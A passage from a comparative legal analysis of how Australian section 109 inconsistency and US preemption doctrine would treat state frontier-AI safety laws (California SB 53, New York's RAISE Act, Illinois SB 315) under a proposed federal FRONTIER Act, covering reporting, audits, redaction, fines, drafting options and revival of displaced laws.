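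Illinois could also argue that Congress would not have wanted to remove a state audit before the federal one starts. But that gap would last only a year, because the longer delay that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes affects the licensed verifiers.

Companies that count as large in Illinois but not under the federal Act are a separate problem, because state law would require them to be audited and federal law would not. The bill directs the Under Secretary for AI Security, the Commerce official who may raise the size thresholds, to set them to exclude developers whose activities present no catastrophic risk. This suggests that the exclusion is deliberate. In Australia, such a company could cite *Dickson*, which held that a state could not punish conduct that Parliament had chosen to leave outside its own offense. In the United States, it would need to rely on *Geier*, and would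 have a reasonable case once the Under Secretary had raised a threshold and explained why. Before that, a judge could see the original thresholds as a rough starting point for the new federal system.

Illinois could reduce the overlap itself by accepting compliance with the federal law, but its Act first requires a federal audit of both the company's risk assessments and its incident reporting. The federal audit checks the company's framework, which must cover incident response but not every report, so state officials would have grounds to refuse.

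### Publishing and redacting

The two sets of laws conflict most directly over what developers may redact from documents they must publish. The federal bill and all three states allow redaction of trade secrets, cybersecurity details, and material whose release would endanger public safety or national security. The federal bill also allows developers to redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which it does not define. The states allow only redactions that are "necessary", a word missing from the federal rule for frameworks and transparency reports.

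Suppose a company's framework explains how its staff decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and who can overrule them. Neither a competitor nor a criminal could benefit from the passage, so none of the state grounds for redaction clearly applies. The company could redact it from the federal version as a risk-prevention mechanism, but California would require the company to publish it on its website.

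The developer can obey both laws by publishing the passage, so it could not rely on impossibility in either country. It would argue instead that the state duty removes a choice that the national law gives it, as the New South Wales anti-discrimination law did to the life insurer in *Goulden*. An Australian court would probably accept this argument even if it found that the national law did not cover the field. The inconsistency would extend only to the passages that federal law lets the developer withhold, and state law would let it redact much of that material anyway.

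American judges would ask whether Congress had a reason to protect the choice to redact. It plainly did, because publishing the details of a safeguard can help people get around it. California would reply that the federal permission applies only to information that a developer publishes "pursuant to this section", and that the state's framework is a different document, published under a different law. That is a respectable argument before textualist judges. But if it succeeded, the company would have to publish in one document a paragraph it had redacted from another on the same website, which would make the federal permission worthless. I expect the state duty would be preempted for those passages and survive for the rest.

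The bill lets a state attorney general who has opted in ask the Under Secretary to review an overbroad redaction and get an answer within 30 days. That process applies only to the licensed verifiers' reports, which no state requires, so a state lawsuit over redactions would not bypass any federal procedure.

Another rule in the bill conflicts even more sharply with state law. A developer that supplies a new model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may postpone publishing its transparency report until it releases the model more widely, as long as it sends the report to Commerce first. State law allows no such delay. If a developer gave a new model to a few banks and power companies so that they could find weaknesses in their own networks, New York would require a public report at the same time. The developer could redact most of it, but the report would still reveal that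 the model existed.

AGORA's text of SB 53 makes an exception where the law strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. The exception would not cover a contract with a bank, and the other two states have no such exception. Congress would have written the postponement into the statute for security reasons, so I would expect a court in either country to hold that a state cannot demand the report early.

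### Stopping a model, or declining to

The FRONTIER Act has no procedure for approving a model. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict one by emergency order, refuse to act, or withdraw an order already made. The three state laws do not let officials withdraw a model on safety grounds, so a state that wanted one withdrawn would have to rely on some other law, perhaps by suing over a public nuisance or an unfair business practice.

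A developer could be unable to obey both federal and state law if a federal order suspended all internal use of a model while its Illinois auditor needed to run it for tests. Under both Australian and US rules, the state requirement would give way for as long as the order lasted. The auditor could still read the company's records, and the developer would still have to submit its reports.

The Secretary could also issue a partial order that bars the public from a model but lets vetted medical researchers keep using it. If a state court then ordered a complete shutdown, the company could obey both orders by switching the model off, but the state would have undone the Secretary's compromise. *The Kakariki* suggests that the state order would give way under Australian law, because Dixon thought that a state officer would have to stand aside once the federal minister had started to deal with a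 particular wreck.

The American answer comes from *Crosby v National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Massachusetts had restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Congress had imposed milder sanctions and let the president adjust them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the state law was preempted because it reduced the president's room to bargain. That case was easier than one about an AI model would be because it involved foreign policy, but the Secretary's power to adjust an order is similar to the president's power to adjust the sanctions.

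A state is in a much better position if the Secretary has not acted. Victoria could clear the Kakariki wreck because the Commonwealth minister had not acted. In *Sprietsma v Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and was killed by its propeller. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. The Supreme Court unanimously let her husband sue the engine's manufacturer under Illinois law, because the Coast Guard's decision did not prevent states from requiring guards. An AI developer could hardly claim more protection if the Secretary had never looked at its model.

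Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer. The developer could use the same point as a defense, arguing that a state order to withdraw the model overrides a choice Congress left to the company. An Australian court might compare this with *Goulden*, but there a statute permitted the insurer to classify risks. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on a developer before release without stating a right to release. The developer's freedom looks more like the airline's power to dismiss pilots in *Ansett v Wardley*, which remained subject to the ordinary law.

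The other argument relies on the clause that makes emergency orders the "exclusive means" of restricting a dangerous model. If anything, that clause helps the states, because a judge would notice that Congress had considered who else might restrict a model and listed only federal bodies.

The Secretary must lift an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and must publish the reasons. If a state then demanded the model's withdrawal over the same danger, it would contradict a formal federal finding and would probably lose in court in either country. The state could still act on a different ground, such as fraud or injuries to individual users.

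### Two fines for one breach

A developer that reports an incident to neither Illinois nor the federal government has made two separate omissions, even if both follow from one mistake. The clearest case of two penalties for the same conduct is a developer that ignores its own safety framework, because it would probably publish a single framework for all four governments. The states list ten matters that the framework must address. The federal bill lists nine, with no separate item on the risks of internal use, so a framework that satisfied the states would need few changes for the Commerce Department.

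Suppose a large developer ignored that framework for ten days in 2029. Each day would be a separate violation under the federal bill, so the maximum federal penalty would be $10 million. The state laws do not specify whether a continuing breach is one violation or several. If each state counted one violation, they could add $3 million. If each state counted every day, California could add $10 million and the other two could add $28 million each, for a total of $66 million. Courts would be unlikely to impose anything close to that, since all three states tie the fine to the severity of the breach.

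A developer can obey all four laws by following its framework, so the objection is only to the combined punishment. Australian courts have taken that objection seriously. In *Ex parte McLean*, the shearer could not face a state penalty for a breach that a federal award already punished. The state offense survived in *Momcilovic*, but there a section of the Commonwealth law allowed for it. A silent national AI law would have no such section. The Commonwealth's general rule against a second punishment would not fill the gap, because it applies to criminal offenses and these penalties are civil. The state fines would probably be void in Australia.

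State safety laws would probably survive in the United States. In *Kansas v Garcia*, the Supreme Court held that an overlap between state and federal offenses does not come close to proving a conflict. The bill's limits on overlapping lawsuits restrict only actions under the federal Act, so a state would not evade them by suing under state law, although the developer would argue otherwise.

American courts are less tolerant of state laws once they find that Congress has occupied a field. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck this down as an additional punishment in an area that Congress had reserved for a federal board. The Court struck down Arizona's registration crime for a similar reason.

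The states' own arrangements for accepting federal compliance come close to those cases. If California designates the federal incident rule as equivalent and a developer declares that it will follow that rule, missing the federal deadline becomes a violation of SB 53. California would then be fining a company for breaking a federal rule, as Arizona tried to do with people who had not carried federal papers. But the developer must have volunteered, so it could not easily complain, and it could withdraw its declaration at any time. The New York State Senate text has the same rule.

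### The ten results

The Australian results assume that the field is catastrophic-risk reporting. If a judge defined the field as "frontier AI", the states would also lose the power to act on a dangerous model that the Secretary had ignored, unless they relied on a general law. If a judge saw the Act as one contribution to "consumer and workplace safety", the incident reports and most of the Illinois audits would survive. The publication duties would fail only for material that a developer may withhold. It is uncertain whether the fines would survive, since Justice Hayne thought in *Momcilovic* that different penalties alone could create a conflict. The American results would change much less, because they do not depend on finding a field.

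| State law | Australian tests | American tests | Would the countries differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour incident report | Probably void, because the national law is complete on the subject | Probably survives, but *Locke* makes it close | Yes, because American judges presume that Congress leaves state safety law alone |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Probably void | Probably survives, with some doubt about companies that federal law leaves out | Yes, for the same reason |
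| Publication of frameworks and transparency reports | Probably void altogether | Survives, except for material that federal law lets a developer withhold or postpone | Partly, because a covered field removes the whole duty and a conflict removes only the excess |
| Demand to run, restrict or withdraw a model | Void if it contradicts a federal order or finding, and otherwise survives | The same | Probably not, because judges in both countries would look at what the Secretary had decided |
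| Fines for ignoring the framework | Probably void | Probably survive | Yes, because *McLean* treats a second penalty as a conflict and *Garcia* accepts the overlap |

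## How do Australian statutes say which state laws survive?

The Australian Parliament often specifies how far a national law displaces state laws, and judges have to infer this only when it does not. Parliament can exclude state laws and list exceptions, declare that state laws can operate alongside its own, or let each state decide whether part of the national law applies there. Congress could use any of these methods in a frontier-AI statute, and its choice would largely determine how much of the California, New York and Illinois laws survived.

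### Excluding state laws, with exceptions

The Fair Work Act 2009, which governs pay, leave and dismissal for most private-sector workers in Australia, has an exclusion clause of this kind. Under section 26, the Act operates "to the exclusion of all State or Territory industrial laws" for any "national system" employer or employee, meaning one the Act covers (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

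Section 26 overrides the main industrial relations Acts of New South Wales, Queensland, Western Australia, South Australia and Tasmania, which it lists by name. It also describes other kinds of state law that it overrides, including general employment laws whose main purpose is to set working conditions, most laws on leave, and laws that let union officials enter workplaces. A state could not avoid the section by repealing a named Act and passing the same rules under a new title, because the new Act would fit one of the descriptions.

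Section 27 exempts eight state and territory anti-discrimination Acts and lists "non-excluded matters" on which states may keep legislating. These include workers compensation, workplace safety, child labor, long service leave, workplace surveillance and shop trading hours. States may also keep rules that are incidental to a listed subject, such as an inspector's right to enter a workplace for safety reasons.

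Several of the exceptions cover subjects that companies had disputed in the High Court. In 1980, Ansett argued that its industrial agreement overrode Victoria's ban on sex discrimination. An airline could not make that argument now, because section 29 of the Fair Work Act makes awards and enterprise agreements subject to state anti-discrimination Acts. The list also includes long service leave, and the companies in *Jemena* had objected to a state levy for it.

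The exceptions in section 27 only stop section 26 from applying. The exception for workers compensation would not help the linesman in *Telstra*, because a separate Commonwealth compensation Act defeated his claim. Section 30 also states that these sections are "not a complete statement" of when the Fair Work Act displaces state law.

The government can change both lists by regulation. Regulation 1.13 of the Fair Work Regulations, on the Federal Register of Legislation, saves further state laws, and regulation 1.14 excludes others. Section 28 lets the government exclude a law that section 27 would have saved. The government still amends these rules, for example through the *Fair Work Amendment (Exclusion of State and Territory Laws) Regulations 2026* (2026), registered on the Federal Register of Legislation on June 19. It can therefore exclude a state law without a new Act of the Commonwealth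 Parliament, although either house can disallow a regulation.

### The warder who wanted a promotion

The authority for exclusion clauses comes from a dispute over a promotion at a Victorian prison. Lionel Wenn, a warder, applied in February 1947 to become a senior warder at Pentridge. He was qualified, but his department refused to recommend him because a 1943 Victorian statute gave preference in promotion to discharged servicemen, and he was not one.

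A 1945 Commonwealth law required employers to prefer returning servicemen when hiring, but not when promoting existing staff. Section 24(2) provided that these rules applied to the exclusion of state laws on preference "in any matter relating to the employment of discharged members of the Forces". Victoria conceded that its rules on hiring and reinstatement were invalid. It argued that its promotion rule survived because the Commonwealth had no promotion rule for it to contradict.

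In *Wenn v Attorney-General (Vict.)* (1948), four judges of the High Court of Australia ruled for Wenn and a fifth gave no judgment. Chief Justice John Latham thought that Victoria would have had a good argument without section 24(2), because a federal law that does not require preference in promotions does not necessarily stop a state from requiring it. But in that section Parliament had declared its law exclusive on the whole subject. Latham reasoned that judges already gave effect to intentions they could only infer from a statute, so they had no reason to disregard one that Parliament had stated.

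Victoria also objected that section 24(2) was really a law about the powers of state parliaments. Latham answered that it defined the area in which the Commonwealth's own rules would apply, on a subject within its defense power. Parliament could reasonably want one scheme for the whole country. Victoria's preference helped only men with a connection to Victoria who had served in certain theaters of war, and Latham thought that seven governments with different rules might cause "great confusion, dissatisfaction and unrest".

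The clause excluded only state laws that required more preference for ex-servicemen than the Commonwealth did. Employers could still choose to favor ex-servicemen. Wenn could rely on the Commonwealth Act, even though it gave him no rights, because it removed the state rule standing in his way.

Justice Dixon agreed that Victoria's rule was invalid, but he warned that a Commonwealth law might go too far if it seemed aimed at preventing the states from legislating rather than at a subject on the Commonwealth's list of powers. The High Court considered the issue again in the *Work Choices* case of 2006, when it upheld the exclusion clause in the Fair Work Act's predecessor. Rumble (2010), in *Manufacturing and Avoiding Constitution Section 109 Inconsistency*, quotes the constitutional scholar Geoffrey Lindell, who saw no good reason to treat "the absence of law" differently from a new law that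 replaces the state's. On Lindell's view, an Australian version of the 2025 moratorium might be valid if it freed companies that the Commonwealth had power to regulate. A state's best argument against it would be the limit Dixon described.

### Leaving room for state laws

Parliament can also state that it does not intend to exclude state law. Under a typical concurrent-operation clause in the *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage Act 2006*, one division of the Act is "not intended to exclude or limit" any state or territory law that is "capable of operating concurrently" with it. The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office identifies similar clauses in the Corporations Act, the Racial Discrimination Act and the main Commonwealth environmental statute.

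*R v Credit Tribunal; Ex parte General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1977) established what a concurrent-operation clause can do. A finance company tried to stop a South Australian tribunal from hearing a case under state consumer laws, arguing that the Commonwealth's Trade Practices Act had displaced them. That Act, however, contained such a clause.

Justice Anthony Mason explained that the clause defeated the claim that the Commonwealth law covered the field, because that claim depends on Parliament's intention and Parliament had stated that it did not intend its law to be exclusive. The clause could not save a state law that directly conflicted with the Commonwealth one, because declaring that both laws may operate does not make it possible to obey both when one requires what the other forbids.

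The limit mattered in *Dickson*, the cigarette case, where Victoria's conspiracy offense failed even though the Commonwealth Criminal Code had a concurrent-operation clause. Rumble notes that the clause was in Chapter 7 of the Code, while the limits on conspiracy that Victoria had overridden were in Chapter 2. The High Court held that the clause could not avoid a "direct collision" with those limits. In *Momcilovic*, by contrast, the clause was among the drug offenses.

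A general clause leaves much open to dispute because it protects only state laws that can operate alongside the national one. A judge would still have to decide whether a state could shorten a national deadline for reporting AI incidents, unless a section of the national law allowed shorter deadlines.

### An open choice between the two

Parliament rarely explains why it chooses one clause over the other. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the Commonwealth on legislation, explained its choice when it designed a national statute for classifying films, games and other media. The existing Broadcasting Services Act had a concurrent-operation clause for its rules on online content, so states could add their own.

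Telstra, the phone company, told the commission that this exposed online businesses to "costly and inefficient jurisdictional inconsistencies". FamilyVoice Australia, a Christian lobby group, wanted the states to keep their powers so that each could adopt stricter rules if its residents wanted them. It called this "competitive federalism".

The ALRC's *Inconsistency of Commonwealth and state laws* recommended that the new classification Act expressly cover the field. States would lose their powers to classify or reclassify content. But the ALRC suggested a narrow field, "the classification of media content and the enforcement of such classification decisions". State criminal laws, such as those against distributing child pornography, would continue.

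Even with the field defined in writing, the ALRC could not say whether one Victorian offense should survive. Victoria prohibits people from using an online service to transmit "objectionable material", and its definition of that material relies partly on the national classification categories. A lawyer could describe the offense as criminal law, which the proposal would preserve, or as the enforcement of classification decisions, which it would override. The Illinois Whistleblower Act would be similarly hard to classify under the FRONTIER Act.

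### Letting each state choose

In 1990 the High Court held that the Commonwealth's power over corporations did not let it legislate for the creation of companies. A fully national company law therefore needed the states' help, and in 2001 they referred the necessary powers to the Commonwealth. The resulting Corporations Act left the states some control through Part 1.1A.

Section 5F of the Corporations Act lets a state pass a law declaring something to be "an excluded matter". Either the whole Act or only the provisions the state names then stop applying to that matter in that state. A "matter" can be an act, an omission, a body, a person or a thing, so a state could exempt a single institution from one chapter.

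Unlike the clause in *General Motors Acceptance*, this prevents any conflict with the state law, direct or otherwise, because the national law no longer applies.

Queensland used the power in its *Water Act 2000*. The Act declared anything the minister did under one of its chapters to be an excluded matter for Chapter 2D of the Corporations Act, which deals with company officers and employees. This was presumably meant to stop anyone from arguing that a minister who gave instructions to a water company had taken on its directors' legal duties.

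A state can opt out by declaration, but the Commonwealth can override that declaration by regulation. Under section 5D of the *Corporations Act 2001*, in AustLII's text, states cannot opt out of some rules, including those on trustee companies.

The Fair Work Act has a narrower version. A state may declare that a public body, such as a local council, is not a national system employer, but only if a Commonwealth minister endorses the declaration. The latest endorsement on the Federal Register of Legislation dates from July 31, 2026.

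States that referred workplace powers to the Commonwealth also have some protection against later changes. If a state concludes that an amendment to the Fair Work Act is inconsistent with listed principles, such as protection from unfair dismissal, it can give three months' notice and withdraw its consent to further amendments. Even then, its employers and workers can stay in the national system.

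### What a Fair Work list would change

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act works roughly like the Fair Work Act, since it displaces state laws on certain subjects and then saves others. But the Australian drafting would solve several of section 9's problems.

Congress could name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as excluded laws, which would avoid arguments over whether an obligation that predates the federal Act is "new". A description of the excluded subjects would cover later state laws, including any that repeated the same rules under another title. A list of exceptions could settle whether New York and Illinois keep their ownership filings and whether California and Illinois keep their whistleblower rules.

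The most useful phrase for Congress to copy may be the one that limits the exclusion of state law to people the national law covers. Section 9 bars some state duties on companies that would have no federal duty in their place. If Congress excluded state reporting laws only for developers with a federal duty to report, a state could still regulate the maker of a symptom-checking chatbot. It could also keep its audit rule for a company too small to need a federal audit.

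A list of named Acts goes out of date. The 2009 Fair Work Act names a Victorian Act of 2010, so Parliament has already had to revise the list. Congress passes AI legislation much less easily, and might prefer to let the Commerce Department update the list by regulation, as the Australian government can. But a Secretary of Commerce with the Australian government's full power could also exclude a state whistleblower law that Congress had meant to save.

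This device reduces uniformity only a little, and companies can see the loss in advance. The National Academy of Arbitrators' *Overview of Labour Arbitration in Australia* (2020) lists discrimination as a subject on which federal, state and territory laws coexist, so an Australian employer must follow both the federal rules and the state or territory rules on it. An AI developer would likewise face up to 50 different whistleblower laws but a single system of audits and incident reports.

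### What a national floor would change

If Congress replaced section 9 with a concurrent-operation clause, an Australian judge could no longer find that the federal Act was the complete law on catastrophic-risk reporting. The state incident-reporting duties, the Illinois audit requirement and most of the publication duties would therefore survive. In an American court, the clause would mainly protect the states from an argument based on *Locke*, the tanker case.

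The clause would not settle the dispute over what developers may redact, because that dispute concerns direct conflict. In *Geier*, the airbag case and the American counterpart to *General Motors Acceptance* on this point, a savings clause did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption.

To create a real floor, Congress would have to expressly authorize stricter state duties and add that the federal permissions to redact or postpone a report do not limit those duties. It would also help to provide, as the Commonwealth drug law does, that a state penalty may differ from the federal one. Otherwise an Australian court might still object to two fines for the same breach, as in *McLean*.

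A floor's main drawback is less uniformity, because any state could add a shorter deadline or a wider audit every year. Developers could often comply everywhere by following the strictest rule, as they can with the three existing laws. That would be harder if one state required them to publish a safety test and another prohibited this as a security risk. A floor would also remove the preemption that persuaded some of the FRONTIER Act's supporters to accept federal duties.

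### What an opt-out would change

An exact copy of section 5F would be a poor fit for AI safety. Texas could declare incident reports by its developers to be an excluded matter, and those developers would no longer have to report to the federal government. Section 5F does not require a state to pass a replacement. A state could use the exemption to attract laboratories while people elsewhere shared the risk of a catastrophe.

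Congress could instead let states opt out of preemption while the federal duties stayed in force, as it has done in banking. A 1980 statute overrode state caps on interest rates for many loans by state-chartered banks, but a state could keep its caps by passing a law to reject the override. Iowa did so, and Colorado followed in 2023. Under that model, California's legislature would have to vote to keep SB 53, and a state that did nothing would have only the federal rules.

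The effect on uniformity would depend on which states opted out. If only California, New York and Illinois did, the largest developers would have almost as many rules to follow as under a floor, because they operate in all three. A deadline for opting out would at least stop more states from doing so later. When Congress passed a law allowing interstate bank branches in 1994, it gave states until June 1997 to opt out, and only Texas and Montana did.

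## Does a displaced state law come back?

In both Australia and the United States, a displaced state law normally stays on the statute book and starts to operate again when the national law ends. So if Congress banned state AI safety laws for three years, or passed the FRONTIER Act and later repealed it, California would not have to pass SB 53 again. It is less clear whether a state could punish a developer for conduct before or during the ban.

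### "Invalid" means inoperative

The High Court explained in a case about eggs why a state law that is "invalid" under section 109 is not permanently invalid. From August 1937, a Victorian marketing board owned the eggs that the state's poultry farmers produced. In November 1939, the Commonwealth made wartime regulations that let it acquire eggs too. Walter Carter and other farmers at Werribee, whom the board could order to report their egg production, argued that the Commonwealth regulations had ended the state scheme.

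The High Court of Australia rejected that argument in *Carter v Egg and Egg Pulp Marketing Board* (1942) because the Commonwealth had not tried to take any eggs. Chief Justice Latham said that if both governments had claimed the same lot, the Commonwealth would have owned it and the state law would have given way for that lot. He read "invalid" in section 109 as "inoperative". The state still had the power to make its law, and if the Commonwealth repealed its own law, the state law would operate again.

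Repealing a Commonwealth statute cannot, however, validate a law that a state had no power to make. If Victoria imposed a customs duty, for example, the duty would be void from the start because only the Commonwealth may impose one.

In *Butler v Attorney-General (Vic)* (1961), the High Court applied Latham's view to Victoria's preference for ex-servicemen, which a Commonwealth law had displaced in the case of Lionel Wenn, the prison warder. After the Commonwealth repealed its law, the Court held that Victoria's preference applied again, even though the state parliament had not re-enacted it.

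### How much of a state Act falls

A state law fails only "to the extent of the inconsistency", which can be small. Queensland and Victoria charge many foreign landowners a higher rate of land tax. Treaties with Germany and New Zealand forbid heavier taxes on the other country's nationals, or on companies its residents own, and a Commonwealth Act gave those treaties the force of law. In *G Global 120E T2 Pty Ltd v Commissioner of State Revenue* (2025), the judges of the High Court of Australia agreed that the surcharge had therefore been inoperative against two German-owned companies and a New Zealander, Francis Stott. The rest of each land tax Act was unaffected.

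In rare cases, section 109 invalidates a whole state Act. Western Australia passed an Act in November 2015 to finish the liquidation of the Bell Group companies, several of which owed the Commonwealth a lot of tax. The Act moved all the companies' property to a state authority. State officials would then decide, in their "absolute discretion", which creditors to pay, and the state would keep whatever they did not distribute. In *Bell Group N.V. (In Liquidation) v Western Australia* (2016), all the judges of the High Court of Australia held that the entire Act was invalid.

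The conflict was fairly plain. Commonwealth tax law fixes how much a taxpayer owes and lets the tax commissioner recover it, while the state Act made payment depend on the agreement of state officials. The harder question was why the judges did not strike out only the conflicting sections and keep the others, some of which would not have conflicted with Commonwealth law on their own.

The judges used a test that Justice Dixon had set out in Wenn's case. A judge must separate the valid parts of a state Act from the invalid parts, unless that would leave "provisions which the State Parliament never intended to enact". The Bell Act depended on the section that transferred the property. Without it, the authority would have had detailed rules for sharing out assets that it did not own. The High Court of Australia also explained that section 109 does not let judges read words into an Act, so they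 could not save the transfer section by adding an exception for the money that the liquidator had to set aside for tax.

Unlike the Bell Act, the three American frontier laws have provisions that can operate independently. An employee's protection from retaliation does not depend on whether the developer has published a framework, so an Australian judge could hold the framework duty inoperative and keep the protection. The yearly audit in Illinois is more likely to fall with the framework and transparency duties, because without them the auditor would have nothing to check.

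American courts also try to keep what they can of a state statute, and they apply the state's own law to decide whether the rest remains valid. SB 53's preemption clause makes California's preference fairly clear, since the statute ceases to apply only to the extent that federal law preempts it.

### Can Parliament remove a conflict after the event?

Parliament can end a conflict by changing its own law. For about forty years, the High Court held that Parliament could do so only for the future.

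The rule came out of *Viskauskas v Niland*, in which the Commonwealth's Racial Discrimination Act displaced the New South Wales Act on racial discrimination. Parliament responded by declaring that its Act "shall be deemed never to have been intended" to exclude such state laws. A student named Metwally had meanwhile complained under the state Act about racial discrimination at the University of Wollongong, and a state tribunal had ruled in his favor.

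The university won in the High Court by four votes to three in *University of Wollongong v Metwally* (1984). The majority held that the state Act had been inoperative until the amendment, and that Parliament could not change that retrospectively. Justice William Deane wrote that a parliament cannot "objectively expunge the past or alter the facts of history". Chief Justice Harry Gibbs was more concerned with fairness, because he thought section 109 should let citizens know which of two inconsistent laws they must obey. The result was hard on Metwally, a citizen relying on an amendment that Parliament had made to help people like him.

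On October 15, 2025, in the land tax case, seven judges of the High Court of Australia unanimously overruled *Metwally* as "manifestly wrong". The Commonwealth had amended its Act on April 8, 2024, so that the treaties no longer protected landowners from state taxes payable since January 1, 2018. Stott and the German-owned companies wanted refunds, and under *Metwally* they could have argued that the amendment came too late to revive the old surcharges. The Court held that the amendment had revived them from 2018 onward, so the landowners got no refunds.

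The judges thought the fairness argument in *Metwally* was too broad. It would apply equally to creating a conflict retroactively, yet the Court had long accepted that Parliament can make effective retroactive laws. The rule was also easy to get around, because Parliament could remove the conflict and a state could then impose the same law again, backdated. Queensland and Victoria had passed backup laws of that kind. No High Court decision since 1984 had applied the rule.

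Courts now compare the two laws as they stand when the question comes up, including any retroactive changes. As with the clause in *General Motors Acceptance*, merely declaring that an Act was never meant to exclude state law will not remove a direct conflict, so Parliament has to change the conflicting rule itself. Other parts of the Constitution may stop a retroactive law that interferes with a finished court case or takes property without just terms. Stott argued that he had lost a valuable claim to a refund, but the judges held that reviving a genuine tax does not count as acquiring property. A revived fine might be harder to defend than a revived tax, because judges are slower to read a statute as retroactive when it affects more fundamental rights.

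### What happens in the United States

The US Supreme Court reached much the same conclusion in *Tua v Carriere* (1886). Congress had passed a national bankruptcy Act in 1867 and repealed it in 1878. The Court held that the repeal had removed an obstacle to Louisiana's own insolvency law, which the state did not have to enact again.

Kansas had banned the sale of alcohol, but in April 1890 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not stop people from selling imported liquor in its original package. On August 8 Congress passed an Act to remove that protection. Charles Rahrer sold liquor from Missouri in Topeka the next day, and Kansas arrested him. The U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Kansas sided with Rahrer, reasoning that the ban had been void for sales like these, so "there was no law, and could be no law, in existence" against them. The Supreme Court disagreed in *In re Rahrer*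 (1891), holding that the existing Kansas statute applied as soon as the Act of Congress took effect. The original obstacle in that case was the Commerce Clause, not a federal statute, but *Tua* shows that the same reasoning applies to preemption.

An American state statute that a court holds to be preempted stays in the state's code unless the legislature repeals it. A court order against enforcing the statute may outlast the federal law, though. If a judge barred California's attorney general from enforcing SB 53, the state would have to ask the judge to lift the order before suing anyone under the statute.

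Companies sometimes argue that a federal law leaves a freedom behind when it ends. Congress imposed controls on oil in 1973 and later let the market take over. When Puerto Rico regulated gasoline prices in the 1980s, oil companies said that Congress had chosen a free market and that local governments had to respect it. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v Isla Petroleum* (1988) that Congress could make such a choice, but it would not assume so without a clear and manifest purpose, and it upheld the local rules. (This is the 1988 decision that Justice Thomas quoted in *Hencely*.)

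The wording of a preemption clause can also end displacement without a repeal. Federal law bars states from regulating fuel economy while a federal standard is "in effect". In 2025 Congress cut the fines for missing the federal standards to zero. Legal Planet's *Does Federal Law Still Preempt State Standards Relating to Fuel Efficiency?* (2026) argues that this type of preemption may have ended, because a standard that carmakers can violate "with complete impunity" may no longer be in effect. The federal government disagrees, and in March 2026 it sued to block California's electric vehicle rules as preempted.

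Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If a future Secretary of Commerce stopped enforcing the federal duties, the states would still be unable to enforce theirs. States could ask for the fuel economy wording in exchange for their support, ideally with a definition of "in effect".

### A ban that expires and an Act that Congress repeals

If Congress enacted the June draft's three-year ban on July 1, 2027, the California, New York and Illinois statutes would operate again on July 1, 2030, the same day the draft's federal transparency and audit duties expired. Developers could not count on a grace period, since Rahrer did not get one.

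The returning statutes would have their old wording, including the computing and revenue thresholds that legislators chose in 2025 and 2026. An Australian state could update a displaced law in the meantime, because section 109 leaves the state's power to legislate intact. An American state might not be able to if Congress had barred it from adopting laws as well as enforcing them. It could try passing an amendment that took effect only when the federal ban ended. Before the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v Wade* in 2022, several states passed abortion bans that would take effect if it did so, though no federal statute had forbidden them to adopt such laws.

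Under the FRONTIER Act, the states would have to wait for Congress to repeal the preemption clause. If Congress repealed the whole Act, the state laws would return. A developer might argue that Congress had chosen to leave AI unregulated, but after *Isla Petroleum* it would need clear evidence of that choice. If Congress repealed only the federal duties and kept the preemption clause in section 9, the state laws would stay displaced, and the states would have to rely on *Murphy*, the sports betting case, to challenge what was left.

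### Violations before the ban

If a developer fails to report a critical safety incident to California in March 2027 and the president signs the FRONTIER Act in July, can California still sue in August?

The state would rely on *Landgraf v USI Film Products* (1994), in which the Supreme Court set out the presumption that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past events unless Congress clearly says so. The company owed a fine before July, and nothing in the bill cancels it. But section 9 stops a state from "enforcing" a covered law, and the state would be enforcing its law when it sued in August.

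The developer could also cite *Hamm v City of Rock Hill* (1964). Black customers had refused to leave segregated lunch counters, and state courts convicted them of trespass. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act while their appeals were pending, and the Supreme Court threw out the convictions by five votes to four. The case is distinguishable because Congress had made the customers' conduct a federal right, and nobody would have a federal right to hide an incident. The developer's better argument relies on the word "enforcing", and it would probably succeed. A sentence preserving liability for earlier violations would avoid the problem.

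An Australian state would be better placed under a law that applied only to the future. The state's duty was operative in March, so the state could still collect the penalty for the breach unless the Commonwealth law also prevented that. Parliament could remove the liability by backdating its law, and the 2025 land tax judgment confirms that it can create a past conflict as well as remove one. Parliament would have less freedom to backdate its law once a court had given judgment.

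### Violations during the ban

If state law was inoperative in 2029, a developer that published no framework that year would have broken no state duty, and the end of the ban would not change that. In Australia, however, the Commonwealth could now repeal its law retrospectively and revive the state duty for the intervening years, which it could not have done under *Metwally*. A company that had relied on the Commonwealth law would have reason to complain, and judges would require very clear words before allowing the duty to be revived this way.

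American law gives more protection, because the Constitution forbids both Congress and the states to punish people for acts that were lawful when they did them. This ban covers criminal penalties and may cover a civil fine severe enough to amount to punishment.

Careless drafting could still expose developers to later lawsuits. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 barred states only from enforcing their AI laws. A state could argue that the duties continued and that it could sue in the eleventh year over what happened in the ninth. A court would probably reject this argument, since a ban that only postponed fines would do little to protect developers. The June draft's ban on "continuing in effect" a covered law was safer for them.

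### The audit that had not started

Section 9 could become law before Illinois's audit duty starts in January 2028. If section 9 were later repealed, a developer might argue that there was nothing to revive, since the duty had never applied to anyone.

*Rahrer* supports the view that a state law can apply for the first time once a federal obstacle is gone. Kansas had never been able to apply its ban to imported liquor in the original package, and it could do so the day after Congress removed the obstacle. The Illinois legislature has already passed the audit section, which would still be on the books with a start date in the past, so the duty would first apply on the day the federal law ended.

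The developer would have a much stronger argument about which period the first audit should cover. It would be unfair to make a developer prove that it followed a state framework rule in years when the state could not require a framework. A court would probably count the first audit year from the repeal, although Illinois could remove the doubt by amending the date.

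## Could Australia pass a frontier-AI law, and which state laws would it meet?

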